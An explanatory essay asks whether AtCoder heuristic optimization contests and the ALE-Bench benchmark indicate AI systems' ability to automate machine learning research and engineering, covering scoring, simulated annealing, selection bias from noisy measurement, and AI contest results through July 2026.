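# Heuristic optimization contests as a proxy for automated research and engineering

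## Heuristic contests and the claim made about them

A heuristic optimization contest is a programming competition on a problem whose best answer nobody can compute in practice. Each competitor writes a program, the organiser's server runs it on many test inputs, and a formula scores the quality of its answers. Competitors spend hours or days changing their programs to raise that score. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, has held its AtCoder Heuristic Contests since March 2021. The Topcoder Marathon Matches are another such series.

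The contests are relevant to AI because they resemble, at least on the surface, much of the work of building machine learning systems. Both involve changing something, measuring the result and keeping the change if the score improves. If the similarity is more than superficial, contest results might indicate how close AI systems are to doing AI research themselves. AI systems overtook the human finalists of AtCoder's world championship in July 2026, so the open question is how much we can infer about research from a win.

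### Two kinds of programming contest

In an exact-answer contest, the judge marks each submission correct or incorrect. A typical problem might ask for the length of the shortest route between two addresses on a road map, which textbook algorithms always find. A program passes only if it prints the right length on all the judge's tests, and once it passes, the competitor has nothing left to gain on that problem. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) puts the International Olympiad in Informatics and the contests on the website Codeforces in this group. Their team, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, the University of Tokyo and AtCoder, built ALE-Bench as a test for AI systems, using 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contest problems.

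A heuristic contest asks for as good a solution as the competitor can find, whereas AtCoder's ordinary contests usually ask for an optimal one, as its *Introduction to Heuristics Contest* explains. Many of the problems in heuristic contests are NP-hard, which means that no known method guarantees the best answer without computing time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. A heuristic is a method that tends to give good answers without guaranteeing the best one.

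Competitors can therefore keep improving a heuristic program. Imajuku and colleagues report that competitors often beat a contest's best score after it closes, and they chose such contests for their benchmark partly because of this room for improvement. By 2025 language models rivalled advanced human competitors on exact-answer problems, and a test that every strong system passes cannot rank those systems. A score with no reachable maximum can still separate two AI systems after both have beaten the best human.

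### How AtCoder runs and scores a contest

Each contest has one new problem. AtCoder had held 49 rated contests by May 2025, and each typically drew about 1,000 participants. Short contests last about four hours and long ones one to two weeks. For 2025, AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System* set a target of six long and twelve short contests. The submitted program usually has 2 to 10 seconds of processor time per test input.

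Relatively standard methods sometimes suffice in a short contest, while Imajuku and colleagues describe success in the long ones as depending on a deeper process of repeated improvement. A ten-day contest also need not involve ten days of work. In a talk for beginners, *AHCの楽しみ方* ("How to enjoy AHC"), 梶原 (2026) advised full commitment for the four hours of a short contest but told the audience to fit a long one around school, work and private life. Any estimate of human working time based on contest length has to allow for that.

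Competitors receive a program that generates test inputs and another that draws what their solution does with them. They can generate as many practice cases as they like and score them on their own machines. When they submit, AtCoder's server runs their program on 50 to 300 other cases, which they cannot inspect, and posts the total, called the public score, on a leaderboard. AtCoder ranks competitors in short contests by this score. In long contests, it reruns the programs after the deadline on a larger, fresh set of cases and bases the final ranking on the resulting hidden score.

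The fresh cases guard against competitors who submit often enough to tune a program to the quirks of the leaderboard cases, which raises the public score without really improving the program. AtCoder also limits how often people may submit, requiring a wait of 30 minutes between submissions in its 25th heuristic contest and 5 minutes in its *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. The hidden cases are still a limited test, because the same generator produces both sets of cases and competitors know exactly what kind of input to expect.

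Raw scores are hard to compare between contests, because a good score may be in the hundreds of thousands on one problem and the hundreds of millions on another. AtCoder therefore converts each competitor's rank into a performance rating from about 0 to 3500, calculated much like a chess Elo rating. A rating of 2800 or more is in the top colour band, red. The human average across the ALE-Bench problems is 1260. In *AHC050 解説*, a commentary on the 50th contest, physics0523 showed that a program that prints a valid answer and ignores the score would have placed about 1,058th, with a performance rating of 358.

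The performance rating measures a contestant's rank among the entrants, so it doesn't measure how close an answer is to the best possible one. AtCoder also combines a person's results over time into an overall rating, giving older results less weight. Imajuku and colleagues advise against using the overall rating for AI systems, because AtCoder designed it to reward occasional brilliant results and a single one can inflate it. They prefer the plain average of the performance ratings.

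### One problem from start to finish

The sixth AtCoder Heuristic Contest, or ahc006, shows what the work consists of. AtCoder (2021) gave competitors 240 minutes for a problem called Food Delivery. A square map runs from 0 to 800 in each direction, with an office at its centre. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. A courier must choose exactly 50 of them, leave the office, visit every chosen restaurant before the matching destination, and return. Travel follows a grid, so the distance between two points is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. If D is the total distance, the score for one map is

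round(10⁸ / (1000 + D))

and the contest score is the sum over 100 maps. A program that fails on even one map scores zero overall.

The formula rewards late improvements more than early ones. Cutting the route from 10,000 to 9,900 adds about 83 points, while cutting it from 5,000 to 4,900 adds about 282. There are too many combinations to check them all. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, a post that accompanied the benchmark, puts the number at roughly 10²⁰⁰.

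A sensible first program is greedy, meaning that it takes whatever looks best at each step and never revises a choice. It could pick the 50 orders whose restaurants and destinations lie closest to the office, then always travel to the nearest stop that the rules allow. This does far better than picking 50 orders at random and visiting their stops in random sequence, which would give a route longer than 50,000 because two random points on the map are about 533 apart on average and the route has 101 legs.

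The next step is to let the program improve its route during the two seconds it has for each map. AtCoder (2025) reused Food Delivery for a beginners' event. In the event's lecture slides, *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1 講義スライド(山登り法・焼きなまし法編)* (takumi152, 2025), the program keeps the chosen orders fixed and changes only the sequence of stops. For example, it can take out one stop and insert it somewhere else. It needs only six distances to work out the effect, so it can try a very large number of such moves before time runs out. In the simplest version, it undoes any move that lengthens the route.

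That simple version gets stuck. It reaches a route that no single move can shorten, although a quite different route would be much better. Simulated annealing, the standard remedy, sometimes accepts a move that makes things worse. If a move adds a distance Δ, the program accepts it with probability

exp(−Δ / T)

where T is a number called the temperature, which falls as the program runs. The slides use the schedule T = T_start^(1−t) × T_end^t, where t is the fraction of the running time that has passed, and give 1000 and 10 as example values for the start and the end. Under those settings a move that adds 100 to the route has a 90% chance of acceptance at the beginning. Halfway through, the temperature is 100 and the chance is 37%. At the end it is about 1 in 22,000. The program roams widely at first and then settles.

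All of this happens inside the program. The competitor works in a second loop, changing the program and testing each change. For example, the competitor might add a new kind of move, which swaps one of the 50 chosen orders for one of the 950 others. The new move may help, or it may take up time that the old moves used better, so the competitor runs the old and new programs on the same generated maps and compares the results.

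Chance makes small improvements hard to detect, because maps differ and annealing depends on random numbers. Suppose the new program is truly 0.5% better on average, and the gain varies from map to map with a standard deviation of 3%. Over 5 maps, the uncertainty in the average is about 1.3% (3% divided by the square root of 5), which is larger than the gain. Over 400 maps it is 0.15%, small enough to detect the gain. Running those 400 maps takes about 13 minutes per program on one processor core, which is a significant amount of time in a four-hour contest.

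The competitor keeps a change if it raises the score, and otherwise reverts it and tries something else. This outer loop, applied to a program or method, is called hill-climbing.

Competitors' accounts show how uneven the gains are. In *コンテスト全体の解説* (a commentary on a whole contest), arr28 recorded 167,612 points for a first program and 204,033 for a second that planned its moves better. The next four changes together added about 4,400 points. arr28 ranked 448th when the four hours ended and, by continuing afterwards, reached a score that would have ranked 247th. Choice of method can matter far more than tuning. In *AHC 058 解説*, itigo (2025) compared two programs for the 58th contest. A simple greedy program scored about 455 million and ranked 680th, while one that used simulated annealing scored about 828 million and ranked 46th. So a competitor needs to recognise which broad approach suits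 the problem and then make small gains within it.

### The work that contests might stand in for

Three kinds of work come up when people ask whether AI could automate its own development. Machine learning research is the search for ways to make systems learn better, and it includes choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Research engineering is the part that implements and runs those experiments, through tasks such as writing training code, preparing data and finding bugs. Performance engineering makes software or hardware faster or cheaper to use while keeping the results correct.

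One project can involve research, research engineering and performance engineering. A researcher suspects that a small language model would make fewer errors if it saw its training examples in a different order, and designs a comparison that would settle the question. A research engineer writes the code for both orderings, trains the model several times with each, and checks that nothing else differed. A performance engineer rewrites the slowest calculation so that each training run takes half as long and produces the same numerical results.

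Food Delivery is a score-given task, meaning that someone fixed the measure of success before the work began and a computer can calculate it. Parts of all three kinds of work can take that form. For example, the performance engineer's code can be scored by its running time, but the researcher's decision to look at the order of examples is much harder to score.

### Three claims, and who makes them

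The strongest statement on behalf of these contests comes from Imajuku and colleagues, who write that ALE-Bench "necessitates longer-horizon reasoning capabilities compared to previous coding benchmarks". They also expect it to serve as a leading indicator of reasoning ability in language models, as exact-answer problems did before it. Getting from there to automated research takes several more steps, and it helps to separate the idea into claims that evidence can test one at a time:

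1. The similarity claim: contest problems have the same structure as tasks in research or engineering.
2. The prediction claim: a person or AI system that does well in contests will also do well at research or engineering.
3. The timing claim: progress in contests indicates when AI systems will be able to automate research.

Imajuku and colleagues say that the contest tasks "effectively mirror real-world optimization challenges", by which they mean industrial problems such as package delivery, crew scheduling, factory planning and power grids. But the tasks can be much simpler than those problems. In Food Delivery, for example, the courier can carry any number of meals at once, knows every order in advance and doesn't have to deliver the food hot. Imajuku and colleagues also compare their benchmark with MLE-Bench, a set of data science competitions from the website Kaggle. They note that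 scores on both can improve continuously, whereas most coding benchmarks only pass or fail a program. But they say MLE-Bench covers a different domain, so anyone who extends their claim to machine learning research has to defend that analogy separately.

The remark about longer-horizon reasoning is part of the prediction claim. Sakana AI makes the same case more broadly, arguing that older benchmarks poorly measure creativity, persistence and the knowledge people gain through trial and error. Researchers need these qualities, and it is reasonable to hope that results from testing them in one setting will carry over to another.

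The ALE-Bench experiments measure only contest performance, not whether the models that score higher also do better research. Imajuku and colleagues write of competitors who refine programs over weeks, but 23 of their 40 problems come from contests of six hours or less. AI systems may also rank highly because they make more attempts. Sakana AI estimated in 2025 that in a four-hour contest a person might refine a program a dozen times at most, while an AI system makes about 100 revisions. If AI systems win through the number of attempts, their advantage should shrink wherever each attempt is slow or expensive, as a large training run is.

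The strongest claim is about timing, and the benchmark's builders do not make it. Sakana AI called its agent's 21st place in a live contest in May 2025 a "turning point" for the discovery of solutions to hard optimization problems, but gave no date for automated research. Readers make the timing claim when they treat a contest result as a milestone toward AI systems that improve themselves. To support it, a forecaster would need to know what share of research work a given level of contest skill corresponds to, and whether the parts of research that no contest covers are likely to be automated at the same pace.

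Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two tasks may share a structure but differ so much in the time and resources each attempt takes that success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Contest results may also predict research ability quite well among today's AI systems, simply because better models tend to be better at everything, yet be useless for predicting when research will be automated if AI reaches superhuman levels in contests years before it does in research.

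## How contest tasks compare with research and engineering tasks

A heuristic contest and a research project can both proceed by hill-climbing but differ in who chose the goal, how long each measurement takes and how far the measurements can be trusted. The table below compares four activities on eight features that bear on the claim that contests resemble research and engineering. The entries for performance engineering and machine learning research describe typical projects, and individual projects vary widely.

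| Feature | Exact-answer contest | Heuristic contest | Performance engineering | Machine learning research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | The organiser | The organiser | Usually the employer, though the engineer often picks which part to speed up | Largely the researcher |
| Ceiling on the score | Yes, passing every test | None that anyone can reach | A physical limit, usually unknown | Tests have a maximum, but the knowledge sought does not |
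| Cost and delay of one measurement | Seconds | Seconds, on an ordinary computer | Seconds for one function, hours for a whole system | Minutes to weeks, often on expensive processors |
| Noise | Almost none | Moderate, and cheap to average out | Low to moderate, because other programs disturb timings | Often high, because repeated training runs differ |
| Whether gains must carry over to unseen cases | Yes, to the judge's tests | Yes, to new cases from a known generator | Yes, to real workloads | Yes, to new data, other models and larger scales |
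| How far standard methods suffice | Often the whole way, once the competitor sees which one applies | Sometimes the whole way in short contests, less in long ones | Far, for the first gains | Far for running experiments, less for open questions |
| Size of the codebase | One short file | One file | Often thousands of lines or more | From a short script to a large shared system |
| Value of a negative result | None | Helps only the competitor who found it | Saves colleagues the attempt | Can be the finding itself |

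One person can keep a whole contest program in mind. The benchmark by Imajuku and colleagues caps the source file at 512 KiB, and many programs are far smaller. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) covers past problems from Hash Code, a team optimization contest that Google used to run. Its starting programs were usually about 200 lines long and read the input, built a solution and calculated its score. An engineer who speeds up a large training system has to find the slow part in code that other people wrote, then change it without breaking whatever depends on it.

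The row on unseen cases also leaves out a large difference. Contest cases all come from one known generator, but researchers have no such generator for a model's future uses. A training method that helps a small model on one dataset may not help a model a hundred times larger, and the only sure way to find out is to train the larger model.

### What one measurement costs

Hill-climbing can go no faster than its measurements. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a competitor tests each version of a program on 100 cases, the program runs for 2 seconds per case, and the computer has 16 processor cores. One evaluation takes

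100 × 2 s / 16 = 12.5 s

so four hours allow about 1,150 evaluations. Now suppose a research team has 8 GPUs, the processors on which most people train neural networks, and each training run needs 6 GPU-hours. The team can do

8 × 24 / 6 = 32 runs per day.

In one hour, the competitor gets 288 measurements and the team gets 1.3.

The wait for each result matters as much as the total number of runs. If each run occupies one GPU for six hours, the team's 32 daily results arrive in four batches of eight. A researcher who wants to learn from one result before designing the next experiment gets four rounds a day. Splitting each run across all eight GPUs would shorten the wait to 45 minutes at best, which still allows only 32 rounds a day.

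Measured figures from contests are close to the illustrative one. Imajuku and colleagues' AI agent took about 10 seconds to test a program on 50 cases, running 13 cases at a time. In the Hash Code experiments, Veličković and colleagues had a language model rewrite the part of each program that ranks possible next steps and evaluated about 10,500 versions in two hours on average.

Sakana AI's estimate of revisions suggests that a person can use far fewer of these measurements than an AI system that writes many versions at once. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* says that automatically generating many candidate programs and selecting among them could be "extremely powerful" in short contests.

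AI systems get fewer attempts when the tasks are closer to AI development. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Seven tasks were about developing models, 15 were about optimizing computer systems, four were about programming GPUs with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and ten were puzzles and challenges. Depending on the model, the average number of versions measured per run ranged from about 2.5 to 16. Slow measurement only partly explains the number of attempts, because the models' working habits clearly differed on the same tasks.

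Researchers can narrow the gap by experimenting on small models that train in minutes, but they still need long training runs at the end to check that the result holds for large models.

### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Cheap measurement has a drawback. Anyone who tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose a competitor writes N versions that are all exactly as good as the current program, and tests each on its own fresh set of n cases. Let s be the standard deviation of the score from case to case, which measures how widely the scores scatter. Each version's average then has a standard error of s / √n, and the best-looking version exceeds its true score by, on average,

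false gain = κ(N) × s / √n

Here κ(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, according to a University of Washington table. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000. If s is 10% and n is 100, the standard error is 1%, so the best of 1,000 versions appears to be about 3.2% better than the current program even though it is no better.

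The false gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from 2.5% for 100 versions to 3.2% for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value and then finds that it yields less than expected. This can happen without anyone cheating, unlike reward hacking, in which someone raises the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

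Versions usually do differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that case. Let q be the standard deviation of true quality between versions, and e the standard error of each measurement. The real share of the best version's apparent lead over the average version is

q² / (q² + e²)

If q and e are both 1%, the highest-scoring of 1,000 versions appears about 4.6% better than the average one, and half of that lead is real. Hill-climbing therefore works well when the real differences between versions are large compared with the noise, but mostly picks versions that scored well by luck when the differences are small.

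It can even make a program worse. If a change truly lowers the score by one standard error, it will still look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, the measured gain averages about half a standard error, and the competitor keeps a harmful change.

Testing every version on the same maps removes much of the problem. A hard map lowers every version's score by about the same amount, so that part of the noise cancels out of the comparison. If the scatter is 10% in total but only 2% after subtracting the average score on each map, the false gain from 1,000 versions falls from 3.2% to about 0.65%.

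Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect of shared cases in their own program, which searches for the machine learning model that best fits a dataset. The program scored each candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. A formula that treats the candidates' errors as independent predicted an inflation of 1.30 percentage points. The measured inflation was only 0.27 points, mainly because every candidate was scored on the same test rows. Part of the gap comes from the formula's use of the approximation √(2 ln N) for κ(N), which gives 2.7 for 40 candidates when the true value is about 2.2.

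Even this small bias affected the results. Across 104 datasets, the program beat two established competitors on 37.5% when it chose candidates by test score, and on 32.7% when it chose them by separate validation data. The bias grows with the time allowed because a longer search tries more candidates, so a program with this flaw will seem to benefit more from extra computing power than it really does.

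Testing every candidate on the same cases does not prevent inflated scores when a small set is reused for a long time. Hu and Tang had small language models from the Qwen family repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The loop's score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

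Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably produce better final instructions. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from the reported gain by scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The hidden score in long heuristic contests plays the same role as those unused questions. In AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), only each competitor's last submission went to the final test, and luck on the public cases could not carry over. But if noise misled a competitor into submitting the weaker of two programs, the final test still scored the weaker one. Short contests such as Food Delivery have no final test, so a lucky submission keeps its points.

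Competitors can protect themselves by testing on 2,000 fresh cases, which takes just over four minutes on the illustrative 16-core computer. With a 10% scatter, this test reduces the standard error from 1% to 0.22%.

### Why training runs suffer more

A research team can't get that protection as easily. Training a neural network uses random numbers that depend on a starting value called the seed, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce models of different quality. Testing one model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show how good the next run's model would be. In a contest, the program runs again on every extra case, so adding cases averages out both the noise from the choice of cases and the noise from the program's own randomness.

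The standard formula for the number of runs that each of two methods needs is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the team will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a real gain. Halving Δ quadruples n. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from the reinforcement learning stage of training, applies this to its own measured variance and arrives at the run counts in the table below. They match a σ of about 5 percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The last two columns apply those counts to the illustrative team with 8 GPUs.

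| Gain to detect | Runs per method | Runs to compare two methods | Days on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 | 2.8 |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 | 6.2 |

Many published gains in reinforcement learning are about 2 points, according to *What Broke & Why*, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. Suppose the team instead spends most of its day on ten methods, with three seeds for each. If all ten are equally good, the standard error of each method's score is 5 / √3 = 2.9 points, and the top scorer will appear about 4.4 points better than it is. With one seed each, it will appear about 7.7 points better.

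Noise varies widely between measures, so the 5-point figure doesn't apply to all training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) covers tests of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into more interpretable parts. On one test, a gap of 0.008 between two single-seed scores was meaningful, while another test required a gap of 0.09. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) cites work on language and vision models in which adding seeds could flip the ranking of methods.

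Researchers can also pair their comparisons. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving both methods the same seeds and data splits. This probably cancels less noise than shared maps do in a contest, because changing the training method alters every later step, and two runs can drift far apart even from the same seed.

### The case for resemblance

These differences concern how hard it is to get evidence, and heuristic contests could still exercise the same skills as research and engineering. A competitor has to guess why a program falls short, design a test, interpret an ambiguous result and decide what to do next. Because the score has no reachable maximum, the competitor also has to decide when an approach has no improvements left, which exact-answer contests rarely require.

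Both kinds of work involve trade-offs. Adding a new kind of move in Food Delivery leaves less running time for the old ones. A researcher with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more training steps, and performance engineers trade memory for speed. Theory may suggest a direction, but finding the right balance requires measurement.

The strongest similarity may be in judging where to spend time. itigo's two programs for the 58th contest showed how much effort a competitor can waste by polishing the wrong approach. The illustrative research team makes the same kind of judgement when it chooses between one careful comparison and ten rough ones. The team loses more from a mistake, but a person who decides well in contests could plausibly decide well in research.

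Some AI researchers already treat contest tasks and research tasks as the same kind of task. Li and colleagues include both puzzles and model development in a single evaluation of AI research and development. Each task comes with an objective, a working but deliberately poor starting program, a time limit and an automatic scorer. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) includes combinatorial optimization, the subject of most heuristic contests, among four case studies of "sustained autonomous research". The AI systems had 12 hours, could run their own experiments and did not see the hidden test results. These choices show that a contest-like format is convenient for testing AI systems, but not that contests require the same abilities as research and engineering.

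Li and colleagues' results give some direct evidence on that point. They scored models from 0 to 1 on how quickly they found strong solutions, how reliably their changes ran correctly, and how well they kept their gains and recovered from setbacks. On puzzles, the models averaged 0.74 for finding solutions and about 0.93 on each of the other two measures. On GPU programming, their lowest score was 0.37, for finding solutions. On model development, their highest score was 0.99, for making changes that ran correctly, and their lowest was 0.74, for keeping gains and recovering from setbacks.

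The same models struggled with different parts of the loop depending on the task, so a high puzzle score would not have reflected their weaknesses in the other two areas. The score for keeping gains compares a run's final result with its highest result along the way. Because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck, some of the apparent loss in model development may be selection bias.

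### The case against, and a reply

The main objection is that contestants are given the objective. In Food Delivery, the only goal is a high score, so a program that scores higher on the hidden cases is better by definition. In machine learning research, a score usually stands in for something else. For example, a researcher who wants a model that reasons well might measure its accuracy on a set of mathematics questions. If accuracy goes up, the researcher still has to ask whether the model reasons better or has merely seen similar questions in training.

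Contests also provide an exact simulator that takes little compute to run. In a delivery contest, for example, the scoring program's route lengths are always correct because the problem doesn't include road closures or late restaurants. Researchers often have to build their own measuring tools, which may take longer than developing the method they want to measure.

Finally, a competitor has no research question to choose. Contests do involve small questions, such as whether a new kind of move helps, but the answers count only if they raise the score. In research, the answer itself can be valuable. The researcher who suspected that the order of training examples affects a model's errors might find that it makes no difference, and other teams could then stop worrying about it. But the negative result is useful only if the experiment was precise enough to detect an effect that mattered, which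 can take many runs, as the table of run counts shows.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that much engineering inside AI companies also has a given objective. A manager may ask for a training run to finish sooner with the same numerical results, or for a model to answer users' questions at lower cost. Neither request involves choosing a research question, and a computer can measure progress on both. Google also based its Hash Code contest on its own software engineering. In the 2015 problem, teams had to place servers in a data centre so that as much computing capacity as possible would survive the failure of any one row.

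This reply is persuasive for performance engineering and for the score-given parts of research engineering. But Hash Code competitors saw a simplified version of the real problem, and turning a messy need into a clean problem is part of an engineer's job. The timing claim also depends on how much of the work in AI development is score-given, which the reply does not establish.

Li and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing current AI systems as "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". They used language models to help judge whether 252 of the best solutions contained a new method, and only three did. When a scorer rewards any improvement, there is little reason to look for a new method if combining known ones is enough.

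### Where exact-answer contests come closer

Exact-answer contests are less like hill-climbing than heuristic contests are, but they resemble some kinds of research more closely. Suppose a problem lists 200,000 meetings and asks for the largest number that one person can attend without a clash. Always choosing the remaining meeting that ends first is correct, and the competitor can prove it by showing that replacing the first meeting in any best schedule with the one that ends earliest never creates a clash. Choosing the shortest remaining meeting instead sounds sensible but can give the wrong answer, and small improvements to that rule won't lead to the correct one. The competitor has to understand why a rule must work, much as a theoretical researcher does.

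Research engineering is also somewhat unforgiving, like exact-answer contests. Veličković and colleagues point out that many of the tests in these contests depend on rare cases that the problem statement doesn't make obvious, so a program that works in most cases can still fail. Similarly, a training script with one subtle bug, such as one that leaks test questions into the training data, can run without errors and produce a worthless result. Performance engineering combines the heuristic and exact-answer formats, because a faster program counts only if its results remain correct.

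Veličković and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI systems would reach the top level sooner in heuristic contests than in exact-answer ones. They argued that heuristic contests accept imperfect answers, often show competitors the test cases that matter, and set problems whose best answers even the strongest human competitors don't know. If those reasons are right, strong results in heuristic contests partly reflect a forgiving format. Research is forgiving in some of these ways, since nobody knows the best possible training method either, but a flawed experiment can mislead researchers for months.

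Exact-answer contests are also limited as a model of research, because the organiser has already solved the problem and knows that a program can pass within the time limit. A competitor who is stuck can therefore be sure that a solution exists, whereas a researcher may be looking for one that doesn't.

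## What AI systems' contest results show

A contest win is stronger evidence of research ability if it came from good ideas rather than a huge number of attempts. ALE-Bench offers some evidence on how much the number of attempts matters, because its experiments varied that number for the same language models. The dates of AI systems' results in live contests help to show whether heuristic contests were ever harder for these systems than exact-answer contests.

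### One attempt and four hours of attempts

Imajuku and colleagues first gave 22 models one attempt at each of their 40 past AtCoder problems, with retries only for programs that failed to run. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, averaged a performance rating of 1044 in C++, compared with the human average of 1260. No model reached a rating of 2000 on any problem.

Four models then worked on each problem for four hours. Each model wrote a program and repeatedly revised it using its scores on 50 practice cases. Every model's average rating rose by more than 400 points. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 841 to 1520, which would place it in the top 22.3% of contestants. Since the model was the same in both tests, the gain came from this hill-climbing.

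o4-mini scored 2104 on AtCoder's overall rating, which rewards occasional excellent results. People with similar ratings reach a performance of 1600 in about 56% of their contests, but o4-mini did so on only 32.5% of the problems. It also reached 2400 slightly more often than they did. Because its results were so uneven, a single high placing is weaker evidence of general skill for an AI system than for a person.

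Memorised solutions probably explain little of these results. The problems and many human programs were already public, but Imajuku and colleagues found no clear change in performance between contests held before and after each model's training data ended. An AtCoder organiser also read the 12 programs rated 2000 or higher and found no sign of copying.

### What a wider search adds

ALE-Agent, Sakana AI's contest system, adds a scaffold to a language model. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run code, read the results, search among candidates and try again. Imajuku and colleagues tested three versions on ten of the problems, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for four hours:

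- The basic version repeatedly improved a single program.
- The next version added expert advice to the prompt, such as how to choose moves for simulated annealing, and gave the model three tries at carrying out each idea.
- The full version also searched widely, writing 30 variations of a promising program at a time and developing the best ones further.

The table compares them with three models that revised their programs without ALE-Agent. The estimated number of responses is the cost per problem divided by the cost per response.

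| System | Responses per problem | Cost per problem | Short contests | Long contests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 270 | $2 | 1012 | 1021 | 1016 |
| o4-mini | about 150 | $7 | 1449 | 1373 | 1411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 70 | $11 | 1160 | 1237 | 1198 |
| ALE-Agent, basic | about 70 | $8 | 1121 | 1213 | 1167 |
| ALE-Agent, with expert advice | about 80 | $11 | 1448 | 1079 | 1264 |
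| ALE-Agent, with advice and wide search | about 890 | $100 | 2285 | 1474 | 1879 |

Expert advice added 97 points, though part of that gain may come from the extra tries. Wide search added 615 points with about eleven times as many responses. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that AI systems can outperform people in short contests "through sheer volume", since o4-mini wrote more than 100 programs per problem and the full ALE-Agent wrote about 1,000.

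But extra attempts help only when some of the model's suggestions are improvements. GPT-4.1 mini gave more responses than o4-mini but scored about 400 points lower.

Research teams can rarely make so many attempts. The illustrative team with 8 GPUs would need two and a half days for 80 training runs and four weeks for 890, so under a deadline it would have to rely more on the quality of each idea.

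### Short and long contests

The full ALE-Agent scored much higher in short contests (2285) than in long ones (1474). Imajuku and colleagues think this suggests that AI systems have trouble matching the more sophisticated solutions people develop over weeks. If they are right, this would weaken the case that contest success carries over to research, which also takes weeks.

The experiment can't settle that, because ALE-Agent had four hours for each problem. The human contestants had between 199 and 343 hours on the five long problems, even if they worked for only part of that time. Some of the gap may reflect the time limit. A fairer test would run the agent for the full length of the contest and check whether its score kept rising.

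Later systems narrowed the gap. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes an agent that averaged 1976 on the same ten problems and 1702 on the long ones. Half of the ten problems are long, so its average on the short ones must have been about 2251, slightly below ALE-Agent's, and all of its improvement over ALE-Agent came from the long contests.

Small differences between such agents' averages mean little. *KAPSO* (2026) reports an average of 1909 for another agent, 30 points above ALE-Agent, but warns that ten contests may be too few to average out the variation between problems. It gives the example of ahc039, where ALE-Agent did far better than in similar short contests.

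Researchers also use ahc039 as a standalone test. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares versions of a coding agent with different assigned values, and the version that emphasised openness outscored the program that won the original contest. The result is impressive, but it covers only one problem, and people also often beat a contest's winning score after it closes.

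Sakana AI reported that ALE-Agent sometimes failed to fix bugs and kept working on parts of a program that contributed little to the score. It also struggled to design algorithms by running experiments and observing how a program behaves, which is probably the contest skill closest to research.

Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) has since added results for newer models. It was last updated on 21 March 2026, before that summer's wins. In its basic setting, each model answers 15 times and the leaderboard uses the answer with the median score on 50 practice cases, to avoid rewarding a lucky best attempt.

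Stanford's AIMS Lab ranks 102 models on the benchmark problems that Imajuku and colleagues collected, but it counts only whether a program was valid. On that measure, o4-mini, from 2025, scores 0.98 and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5 scores 0.96. Almost any recent model can write a program that runs, so the ranking shows little about how good the programs are.

### Live contests up to July 2026

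In the 2025 AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, an OpenAI model competed against the human finalists for ten hours, without help and under the same rules. It led for most of the contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, who overtook it near the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent won the 58th heuristic contest, a four-hour event with 804 human entrants. Sakana AI put the cost at about $1,300. The agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times in total, or about 20 times a minute. Its results across contests, however, corresponded to 66th place among active users.

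The problem's author, itigo, expected language models to do badly because he thought a high score required insight from experiments. After reading the logs, he told Sakana AI that he saw no such insight in them, and that people were still better at the greedy part of the solution. The agent won with a form of simulated annealing he had not anticipated, which it found by trying a vast number of variations. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests at AtCoder, also said the agent went beyond the solution the organisers expected.

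These comments suggest that wide search can lead to a new method without the reasoning a person would need to find it. That could be useful in research wherever it is practical to make many attempts.

OpenAI's system won the two-day 2026 heuristic final in July. Competitors had to place mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 stage to produce 100 required levels of brightness. They could change the parts at most 200 times, so they needed a design that could produce many levels with few changes. 안 reported for the Korean broadcaster SBS that the AI system scored about seven times as much as the best human, although a human briefly led on the second day.

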